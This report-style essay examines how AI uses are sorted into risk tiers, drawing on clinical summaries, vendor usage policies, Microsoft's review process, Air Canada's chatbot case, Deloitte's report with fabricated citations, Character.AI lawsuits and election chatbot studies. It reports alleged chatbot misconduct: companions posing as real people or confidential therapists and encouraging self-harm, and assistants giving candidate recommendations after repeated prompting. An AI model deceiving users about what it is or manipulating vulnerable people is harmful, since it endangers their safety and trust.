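Human notes contain errors too. A social worker who writes up a visit that evening will forget some of it and soften some of the rest. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reviewed summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. They rated the AI's summary higher overall in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it left out less. In a two-week trial by Joung and colleagues with four South Korean social workers, an AI scribe picked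 up information that the workers had missed during the interview.

Doctors seem to find the summaries useful in practice too. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on a summary tool that US hospitals are rolling out. Most of the feedback was positive, but the physicians often reported inaccuracies. Omissions and confusing passages were more common than invented details. In one dangerous invention, the summary described a patient's heart valve disease as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate".

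The evidence that these tools save time is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found no statistically significant time saving when physicians used AI summaries to answer questions about patients, although 87.5% of them expected the tool to make them faster. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) mentions a randomised trial of software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, which also found no change in how long the reports took. Users may benefit in other ways, such as having a less tiring day, and a short test may miss savings that build up when a doctor opens the same file repeatedly.

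The strongest reason not to put every such tool in a high tier is the time it would take to check their output. Suppose a council has 400 social workers who each record five 45-minute visits a week, which makes 1,500 hours of audio. If they had to listen to all of it, each would lose nearly four hours a week, probably more than the tool had saved, and the council would go back to notes from memory. Checking only the notes that lead to a refusal of care or a child protection decision would take a small fraction of that time.

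### What raises the stakes

The councils' tools do the same task as a tool that takes the minutes of a staff meeting. The two differ mostly in whether anyone can still discover an error and in how the text is used afterwards.

An office that deletes the recording loses the only thing that could settle a dispute about what someone said. It may have good reason to delete it, since a recording of a home visit is full of sensitive information. But the Commission exempts summaries of medical reports on the assumption that the reports still exist. When the audio of a conversation is deleted, no original remains to check the AI's summary against.

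The best person to check a note is someone who was in the room, particularly on the same day. A social worker who has just talked to a client will recognise a false suicide warning at once, but a colleague who inherits the case a year later won't. The client would recognise it too, if someone showed them the note. People who weren't there are much worse at checking, even when they have the source. In *CARE* (2026), a paper about software that flags errors in medical summaries, clinicians compared AI summaries with the source documents. Even when flags pointed out the invented sentences, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of them. The figure is rough because only three clinicians took part and all were co-authors, but they had more help and motivation than most busy staff.

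Text also becomes more dangerous when it is used as evidence, because other people and other software build on it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studied this in medicine by inserting unsupported diagnoses into patient records and testing whether AI summaries repeated them. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions against the full record judged 14 to be unsupported and most of the others reasonable. Either some of the insertions weren't errors, or an expert looking for false diagnoses can miss plausible ones.

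*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that AI summaries of police incident reports can strengthen the tone of the original and so amplify a subtle bias in the officer's wording. An investigator who reads only the summary could then get a more suspicious account than the officer wrote.

By these standards, the Commission's court transcript is a mixed case. The judge, the lawyers and the parties were present and can object to a mistake while they remember the hearing, which is better protection than most social work clients have. But the transcript is evidence from the day it enters the file, and an appeal court may read it years later, when nobody remembers the exact words. When the Commission mentions searching the transcript, it assumes that the court still has the audio, but its classification would be the same if the court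 had deleted the recording.

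## Corporate policies: vendors' restricted uses and companies' internal reviews

Most of the courts, councils and agencies described so far get their language models from a few developers. Each developer publishes a usage policy that its customers must accept. The policy lists prohibited uses and uses allowed only with safeguards. Many companies also sort their own AI projects by risk before launch, but outsiders rarely see those ratings.

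### Three developers' rules for high-stakes uses

Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) all want a person involved when AI output could seriously affect someone's job, home, health or money. They differ on when that requirement starts and what the person has to do.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and had not changed by September 2026.

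| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | Recommending something about a particular person in one of 11 areas | Automating an action that materially affects a person | Automating a decision that materially harms a person's rights |
| Fields | Closed list, each area defined | 12 areas, given as examples | 7 areas, given as examples |
| What the human does | A qualified person reviews the output and can change it | "Human review" | "Human supervision" |
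| Telling the person affected | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Police decisions | Banned, even as suggestions | Need OpenAI's approval | Not named |

All three name employment, housing, insurance, health, law and finance. Only OpenAI includes critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, both of which also appear in the EU Act. Google doesn't mention education or migration, though its list is open-ended.

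Suppose a landlord has a model rank 40 applications for a flat, looks at the ranking and picks a tenant. The landlord has probably done enough under OpenAI's and Google's rules, because a person made the decision. Anthropic's rules treat the ranking itself as a high-risk recommendation, so the landlord must have enough training or experience to evaluate it, review it "meaningfully" and tell applicants that AI was involved. The European Commission and the US personnel office differ in a similar way on hiring software, though the duties Anthropic imposes are much lighter than the EU's.

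OpenAI and Google do not explain what counts as review or supervision. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment, who accepted the choices of good software almost automatically, could have met either standard. Anthropic's word "meaningfully" is better, but the company doesn't define it and has no equivalent of the personnel office's rule that officials must write their own justification.

### What Anthropic exempts

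Anthropic defines its 11 areas precisely enough to settle many borderline cases. The employment area covers setting a worker's shifts as well as hiring and firing. The education area covers grading an exam that decides whether someone graduates, unless the exam is multiple choice.

It then exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" related to a high-risk recommendation, as long as the output isn't the recommendation finally delivered. It also exempts applying a fixed rule that leaves the model no judgement about the person.

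The exemption for summaries would cover summaries of the care records that Rickman studied. If a social worker reads a Claude summary of an older woman's file and then decides on her care, Claude hasn't made a recommendation, so the policy requires neither a qualified review of the summary nor disclosure to the woman. Unlike the European Commission, Anthropic doesn't require someone to read the original as well for the exemption to apply.

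Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour: paying an insurance claim in full, approving care a clinician has ordered, and granting a healthcare service or a public benefit.

If an insurer receives 10,000 claims a year and waives review of the 7,000 that the model recommends paying in full, staff review only the other 3,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours instead of about 1,670, and the reviewers spend those hours on the people who could lose money. The waiver is less safe for public benefits, since an agency that overpays someone by mistake may later demand the money back.

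The waiver doesn't cover hiring. That seems right, because an error in an applicant's favour can put other people at risk, as errors by ICE's résumé tool did.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The three companies changed their lists in different directions, and not always by much.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The new text applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. A company that ranks applicants for its own human resources department might have argued in 2025 that the requirements didn't apply because no consumer saw the output, but it can't easily argue that now.

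Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, reports that Anthropic considers the high-risk duties unchanged. Cornelißen adds that once a rule is explicit, a firm's customers or its own lawyers can hold the firm to it.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the two versions and found that automatically generated content published for outside readers no longer counts as high-risk. Previously, publishers had to have a person review such content and disclose the use of AI. Anthropic still bans disinformation, but that ban is aimed at deception. An automated local news site could wrongly name someone as a suspect without its publisher intending to deceive anyone, and thousands of people could read the article.

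Anthropic also added rules for hardware, such as vehicles, factory machinery and devices that give drugs to patients. If the equipment acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose. This is the strongest safeguard in any of the three policies, because a speed limit built into a robot arm still works when the operator is distracted, and lending has no similar backstop if a loan officer stops reading.

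OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), published that October, prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in 13 sensitive areas without human review. The main change in the November 2026 version was to refer instead to "high-stakes actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone. (The number of areas fell to 12 only because OpenAI merged law enforcement with national security.) The new wording suits AI agents, which fill in forms and move money. An agent that submits someone's visa application with the wrong date of birth hasn't made a decision about them, but the mistake could lead to a refusal.

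In 2025 OpenAI also reworded its rule on professional advice to prohibit the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note from the law firm Baker Donelson, likened the change to Anthropic's revisions that August. The rule now applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others, so a person who asks ChatGPT about their own rash is clearly not breaking it. A start-up that sells a dermatology chatbot with no dermatologist involved probably is.

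Google made its change earlier, in December 2024. Until then, its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions affecting people's rights or well-being and did not mention supervision. The newer version permits them if a human supervises. Google's rules have also varied by product. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited developers from using the service in clinical practice or to give medical advice, even with a doctor involved.

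### What a developer can and can't check

OpenAI used to check uses before they went live. The company stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and stopped requiring them to register their applications the following month, according to the changelog in its policy. Since then it has relied on monitoring, but it has brought back prior review for customers in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and for services that resell direct access to its models.

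Monitoring shows a developer what a customer sends to the model and what comes back. The developer can see that someone is ranking job applicants, but not whether a recruiter then read the applications or whether the applicants learned that AI was involved, both of which the high-risk rules cover. The usual penalty is loss of access. Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas Rijo notes that the 2025 version of its policy required it to have learned of one.

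Customers can also switch vendors. The landlord who doesn't want to tell applicants about the AI can use a model from OpenAI or Google, whose policies don't require that disclosure.

All three companies allow themselves exceptions. Google may make one where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. OpenAI may exempt particular partners, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. These exceptions matter most for policing. Anthropic's published policy bans using Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, which would rule out much of what critics fear from tools like ELITE. But the public can't tell from the policy what a given agency's contract allows. OpenAI has at least published principles for such work, under which it won't support mass domestic surveillance or high-stakes decisions without appropriate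 human judgement.

The European Commission counts high-risk uses as part of a broadly marketed tool's purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. A developer that lets customers use its tool for hiring decisions if a human reviews them has not excluded that use.

### Microsoft's review of sensitive uses

Usage policies govern what customers do with a vendor's AI. For their own products, companies need a way to find the risky projects among hundreds of ordinary ones. Microsoft has documented its method better than most.

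Microsoft separates "restricted", "sensitive" and "unsupported" uses in its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central team that writes the company's rules, sets specific limits on restricted uses. The company reviews sensitive uses case by case, a process it began in 2019.

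The review starts with the product team, which fills in an impact assessment that describes the system, its users and the people it could harm. The team has to report the project to the central office if a foreseeable use could do any of the following:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

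The test also covers foreseeable misuse, so it is wider than the EU Act's, which covers only the intended purpose. It doesn't depend on the name of the task either.

Specialists from the central office then work with the team and can add requirements to the standard ones. Microsoft's blog post *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls this "hands-on counseling". Harder cases go to a panel of experts and, if necessary, to senior management. Before launch, a central oversight process checks that the team has dealt with the risks.

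A project can need this review even when it sounds harmless. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a case study of a memory feature that went through the sensitive-use process because of its privacy and security implications. An assistant that remembers a user's questions about debt or illness holds very personal information, even though "memory" would look like a minor convenience on a list of tasks.

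The review has sometimes ended in a refusal. In one early case, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in officers' body cameras and patrol cars.

Microsoft said in its 2024 transparency report that its review team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. In 2024, according to Microsoft, healthcare and the sciences were notable growth areas, and its pre-release reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service. Three hundred cases a year is about six a week, few enough for a specialist team to examine properly. But the figure doesn't show how many projects should have been submitted and weren't.

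The weak point of the process is that the product team, which has a launch date to meet, makes the first judgement. Even an honest team can get it wrong, as Schnitzer and colleagues found. Microsoft could measure these errors by having the central office rate a random sample of projects that nobody submitted.

A review at launch is also of little use for judging a product that changes afterwards. IT Brief UK reported in September 2026 that Microsoft argues AI agents need more continuous oversight because their risks change as they interact with users and other systems. The company has put systems with significant cyber uses under some of its strictest controls.

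### How banks rate their models

Banks have sorted models by consequence for longer than technology companies have. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on model risk, meaning the losses and bad decisions that follow when a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have each model tested by people who didn't build it, and put more effort into the models that matter more.

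The regulators let banks set their own risk tiers. Banks typically sort models into three tiers, based on how much money depends on the model, how many decisions rely on it, how complex it is, and whether anything else would catch a mistake. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stressed that smaller banks could fit their testing to their own risks and did not have to revalidate every model each year.

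Because the tier depends on reliance, it can change even if the software stays the same. A bank might try out a credit-scoring model on 500 small loans and put it in the lowest tier. If the same model later sets the limits on $3 billion of credit cards, it belongs in the top tier. Its classification under Annex III and the federal high-impact test would not change, since it does the same task and is just as much a basis for each decision as before.

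But banks mostly measure what a model could cost the bank. Suppose a fraud model wrongly freezes 2,000 customers' accounts for three days, while a pricing model misvalues a bond portfolio by $20 million. The bank spends some staff time on the frozen accounts and apologizes, but some of the customers miss a rent payment. If the bank rated models by money at risk, it would rate the bond model much higher than the fraud model. For its tiers to track stakes in the sense used here, the bank would also have to count harm to customers.

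The 2011 approach has two features that most corporate reviews lack. People with no stake in a model's success test it, and government examiners can ask to see the inventory and the ratings and can criticise a bank that has rated a model too low.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. He bought his tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

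Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and won in February 2024. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was reliable and another part wasn't. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

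Nobody outside Air Canada knows whether it sorted its AI uses into risk tiers or, if it did, which tier the chatbot was in. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. A low rating is a reasonable guess, because none of the major lists includes "customer service" and the policies described above would probably treat an explanation of fare rules as general information.

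The harm to Moffatt was modest, so a low tier might have been defensible. But a label like "customer service" leaves out the number of people affected. If a chatbot answers 200,000 fare questions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, 1,000 people have bad information about what they will pay. Most would never recover the money. Moffatt could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot.

Testing the chatbot against the published fare rules before launch would have helped, and so would reading a sample of its conversations each month. A human in the loop wouldn't have helped, because no airline can have staff approve every line of a live chat.

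### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In late 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations, and they can lose a benefit payment as a result.

The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that don't exist, including a book attributed to a real law professor. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, a corrected version added a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

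Deloitte's internal rating of the use is unknown. The report's first version didn't disclose the AI, which suggests somebody considered it routine research support. According to the later disclosure, the department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account, so a rule that allowed only approved tools would have permitted it. Anthropic's current policy would exempt the same work, since research and drafting for a report don't involve recommendations about a particular person.

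Yet the report assessed whether a system that cuts off people's income follows the law. Deloitte had found real problems, including that the system's rules were hard to trace to the legislation. The false references gave ministers an easy excuse to ignore those findings, and made them harder to act on because ministers had to ask which of the legal authorities were real. There is no evidence that a jobseeker lost money because of the false references. As with the Mississippi court order, reviewers either didn't check the citations or missed the false ones.

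People outside the companies exposed both cases. Moffatt had a screenshot and was willing to sue, and Rudge knew the legal literature. An error in an internal report, or in a chat that nobody saved, would probably have stayed hidden.

### Who sees the ratings

Outsiders get far less information from companies than from governments. US federal agencies publish inventories, however incomplete, and the EU will keep a register that includes exempted systems. Microsoft publishes totals and case studies that it chooses itself. Readers of its reports can't look up a product's rating.

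Companies have some good reasons to keep their internal reviews private. A detailed review may describe weaknesses that attackers could use, or products that competitors haven't heard of. Teams might also be less frank if they expected their assessments to appear in the press or in court, and a cautiously worded review is less useful to the specialists who have to fix the problem.

Flexibility also lets a company change its list within weeks of discovering a new kind of misuse. OpenAI announced its rule on high-stakes actions in October 2026 and brought it into force 30 days later, while the EU took more than three years to pass its Act. But a company can remove an entry just as quickly, with no public debate, as Anthropic did with automated publishing. In that case, Anthropic published both versions, so a journalist could compare them.

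The people a bad product would harm take no part in a company's review. Lawsuits and embarrassment give managers some reason to be careful, but a C$650 award is a small deterrent for an airline. Losing part of a consulting fee and making headlines around the world probably had more effect on Deloitte.

Outside assessors could make the ratings more trustworthy, and the leading developers have begun to give some of them access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It covers only the developer, so an insurer that builds a claims tool on one of those models would still do its own rating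 of the tool, and the assessors would have no reason to review the insurer's work.

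## Uses the lists did not name: companion chatbots and voting information

Most lists are built around decisions about people, such as whom to hire, who receives a benefit or whom immigration officers visit. Some chatbots can do serious harm without making such decisions. A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and may talk with the same user for months. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can gradually take on that role, and it also answers practical questions, such as when to register to vote.

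### Companions under the EU Act

Annex III has no entry for companion chatbots. The nearest is emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Typed messages are not biometric data, so the list leaves out a companion that infers a user's mood from their messages. It probably covers one designed to infer mood from tone of voice, though the second may be no more dangerous.

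Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. This helps when a chatbot is presented as human, but it does less for a lonely teenager who depends on a character despite knowing it is software.

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended this. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot changed what the user did, which is hard if the user was already unwell.

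A companion chatbot that the Act does not ban must carry a notice but faces few other requirements. Its provider does not have to test how it responds to a suicidal user before release or report a death afterwards, though the Act would require both for a high-risk system.

Like the companion robots that Ebers mentions, these chatbots could be added to Annex III only if Parliament and the Council amended the Act, and nobody appears to have formally proposed that. In a non-binding resolution of November 2025, Parliament instead called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media. In 2023 it had wanted Annex III to include the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, which also influence people without deciding anything about them, but the final Act does not list them.

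### Character.AI: allegations, a ruling and settlements

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that are mostly created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, its two founders and Google. She claimed that long, intimate conversations with the site's chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In her complaint, she alleged that his mental health declined severely after he began using the app and that the program passed itself off as a real person and even a lover (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Other families alleged that chatbots had encouraged their children to cut themselves and had sent them sexually explicit messages (Axios, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits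 over teen suicides*).

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed. The defendants had argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in its design, such as a missing age check, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

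At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened to Setzer, and no later trial did so. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

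In October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The Kentucky Attorney General sued the company soon afterwards, alleging that the change removed only one feature and that a newer feature, Stories, still let minors set up explicit and romantic scenarios between bots.

### The bankruptcy and the users' data

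The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, as well as internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. It is unclear what those scores measured, but a regulator that could demand incident reports might have asked about them much earlier.

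The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia jointly opposed the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling such data and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told testers from consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

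On 2 December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform. The buyer will keep the service running but will not receive under-18s' accounts or data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### Similar claims against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, and assisting with violence or suicide or failing to discourage them.

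Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco that day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after long conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). These too are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

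The OpenAI suits concern ChatGPT, which an entry for "companion chatbots" could miss. If the entry depended on intended purpose, as Annex III does, it would cover Character.AI but probably not ChatGPT, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant.

### What legislators did

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but exempts customer service bots, among others. Because the definition depends on capability, the law may cover a general assistant whatever its maker calls it.

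The law requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
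- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

These duties suit the product better than the EU's high-risk duties would, because legislators wrote them with suicidal users in mind. But the protections for known minors do not cover a teenager who enters a false birth date. The yearly report also counts only the crises the chatbot detected, so an operator whose software misses most of them will report a misleadingly low number.

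In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably do things such as encourage self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a total ban for minors, since no developer can promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful. That month, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would impose such a ban nationwide.

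### Elections in Annex III

Point 8(b) of Annex III covers AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It is one of the few entries that do not depend on a decision about an individual, but it does require intent. The European Commission's draft guidelines say a system must be directed at electoral influence and not "merely be incidentally capable of it", as quoted in *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations.

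The European Commission gives these examples.

| Tool | Classification | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz that matches a voter's views to a party | High-risk | Steer the voter to the wrong party |
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate | High-risk | Mislead voters about the candidates |
| Software that decides who sees a political advert | High-risk | Show some voters only one side |
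| Chatbot that gives voting dates and places for an election authority | Not listed | Make the voter miss the election |
| Software that only scans and counts ballots | Not listed | Miscount votes |
| Software that drafts slogans for a party to review | Not listed | Little, if the party reads them |

The ballot counter is the most surprising exclusion, because a miscount could change who wins. The exclusion is easier to accept where officials keep the paper ballots and check a sample by hand, but the ballot counter is excluded whether or not they do.

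The draft excludes general assistants if they have sufficient safeguards, such as replying that they cannot give voting advice. EPD infers that an assistant without such a safeguard could count as a voter-advice tool and be high-risk. It wants the Commission to say so plainly and explain which safeguards are enough.

### Testing the neutral task

The information chatbot sounds like the safest tool in the table, but two studies in 2026 found frequent errors in exactly that task.

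On the eve of the November midterm elections, the US broadcaster NPR reported on a study of chatbots' answers to voters' questions (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, ran the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It put real voters' questions to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

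Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the deadline.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. The study, which is still under way, counts bad answers but does not measure how many voters acted on them. People may also phrase questions differently from the researchers or check the official site.

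The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, published more of its method. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five misleading ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with official sources.

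In English, 6% of those answers were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, so the researchers say that 12% could have meaningfully misled a voter. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, which the researchers' coding rules define as mainly right but still able to lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. The share of risky answers may therefore be nearer 29%, the total for all three groups when rounding is taken into account. In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

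These rates are probably higher than the national rates, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They asked each question once, and they too tested five of the six models through developer interfaces. Still, the best model gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and the worst to 61%, so the label "election information chatbot" covers products of very different quality.

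The models did much better with the misleading questions. They usually refuted false claims about things like voting machines, and none affirmed them more than 4% of the time. This may be because developers have had years of bad publicity about election conspiracy theories. Registration deadlines get less attention, differ from state to state, and change often.

If a million voters each asked one question about voting logistics, 59,000 would get a misleading answer at the 5.9% rate. Even if nine in ten of those already knew the rule or checked elsewhere, 5,900 would risk losing their vote.

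Other evidence is more favorable to chatbots. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as those who used search engines. Accuracy has also improved since 2024, when half the answers in a test by the journalist Julia Angwin and the scholar Alondra Nelson were inaccurate, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now draws on voting data that a nonprofit, Democracy Works, compiles with election officials, which is a better safeguard than a warning label.

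### When an assistant gives voting advice

NPR also tested five chatbots, posing as three New York voters with different politics. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be "in a hurry", all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most people use ChatGPT. Anthropic said users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September.

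A small test in one state can't show how often this happens, but it points to a problem with the Commission's approach, which keeps an assistant off the high-risk list if it refuses. That approach treats a chatbot that accurately matches voters to parties as high-risk, but not one that refuses firmly and gives the wrong polling day.

Still, there is good reason to regulate how chatbots match voters to parties. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's APARC, describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which left-leaning policy views led five AI models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. It attributes the results to which sources the models could access, so a developer could tilt the advice without meaning to.

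### Harm without a decision

Companion and voting chatbots fall outside the lists for much the same reason. The federal high-impact test depends on a decision or action, and most of Annex III covers decisions that institutions make about individuals. With these chatbots, the user acts on the output, for example by staying home on election day or withdrawing from their family, and no official keeps a record of the reason.

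Private conversations with a chatbot also lack the usual safeguard of human review. An official handling a benefits claim can compare the output with the evidence, but here the only person who can check the answer is the user, who asked because they didn't know it or who trusts the chatbot because its replies have been kind.

A list can cover such harm. Microsoft's internal review includes any foreseeable use that could cause significant psychological injury, whether or not anyone makes a decision. But almost any chatbot with millions of users could foreseeably injure someone, so a legal tier worded like that would include most of them. California's law avoids this problem by applying a few specific duties to a broad category instead of all the duties of a high-risk tier.

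### Whether other law is the better tool

One reply is that these uses don't belong on a risk list, because consumer, product liability and child safety law already deal with them. A court can consider what a product did, so nobody has to predict and name the use in advance. Lawsuits can also compensate families, which Kaminski says risk regulation tends not to do. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. Regulators can act too. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025, partly because it had no effective way to keep children out.

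Some people think even this goes too far. FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway gave the constitutional question only a cursory analysis. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that lawsuits could either give plaintiffs false hope or overrun the AI industry. A risk tier would also raise free-speech questions, though a duty to test a product is easier to defend than liability for a particular sentence it produces.

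So far, liability seems to work slowly and leave little for others to learn from. Garcia's suit took about 15 months to settle and ended without any finding about the design. Character.AI is now bankrupt, and people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what they are owed. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful only if it expects to still be in business when it has to pay.

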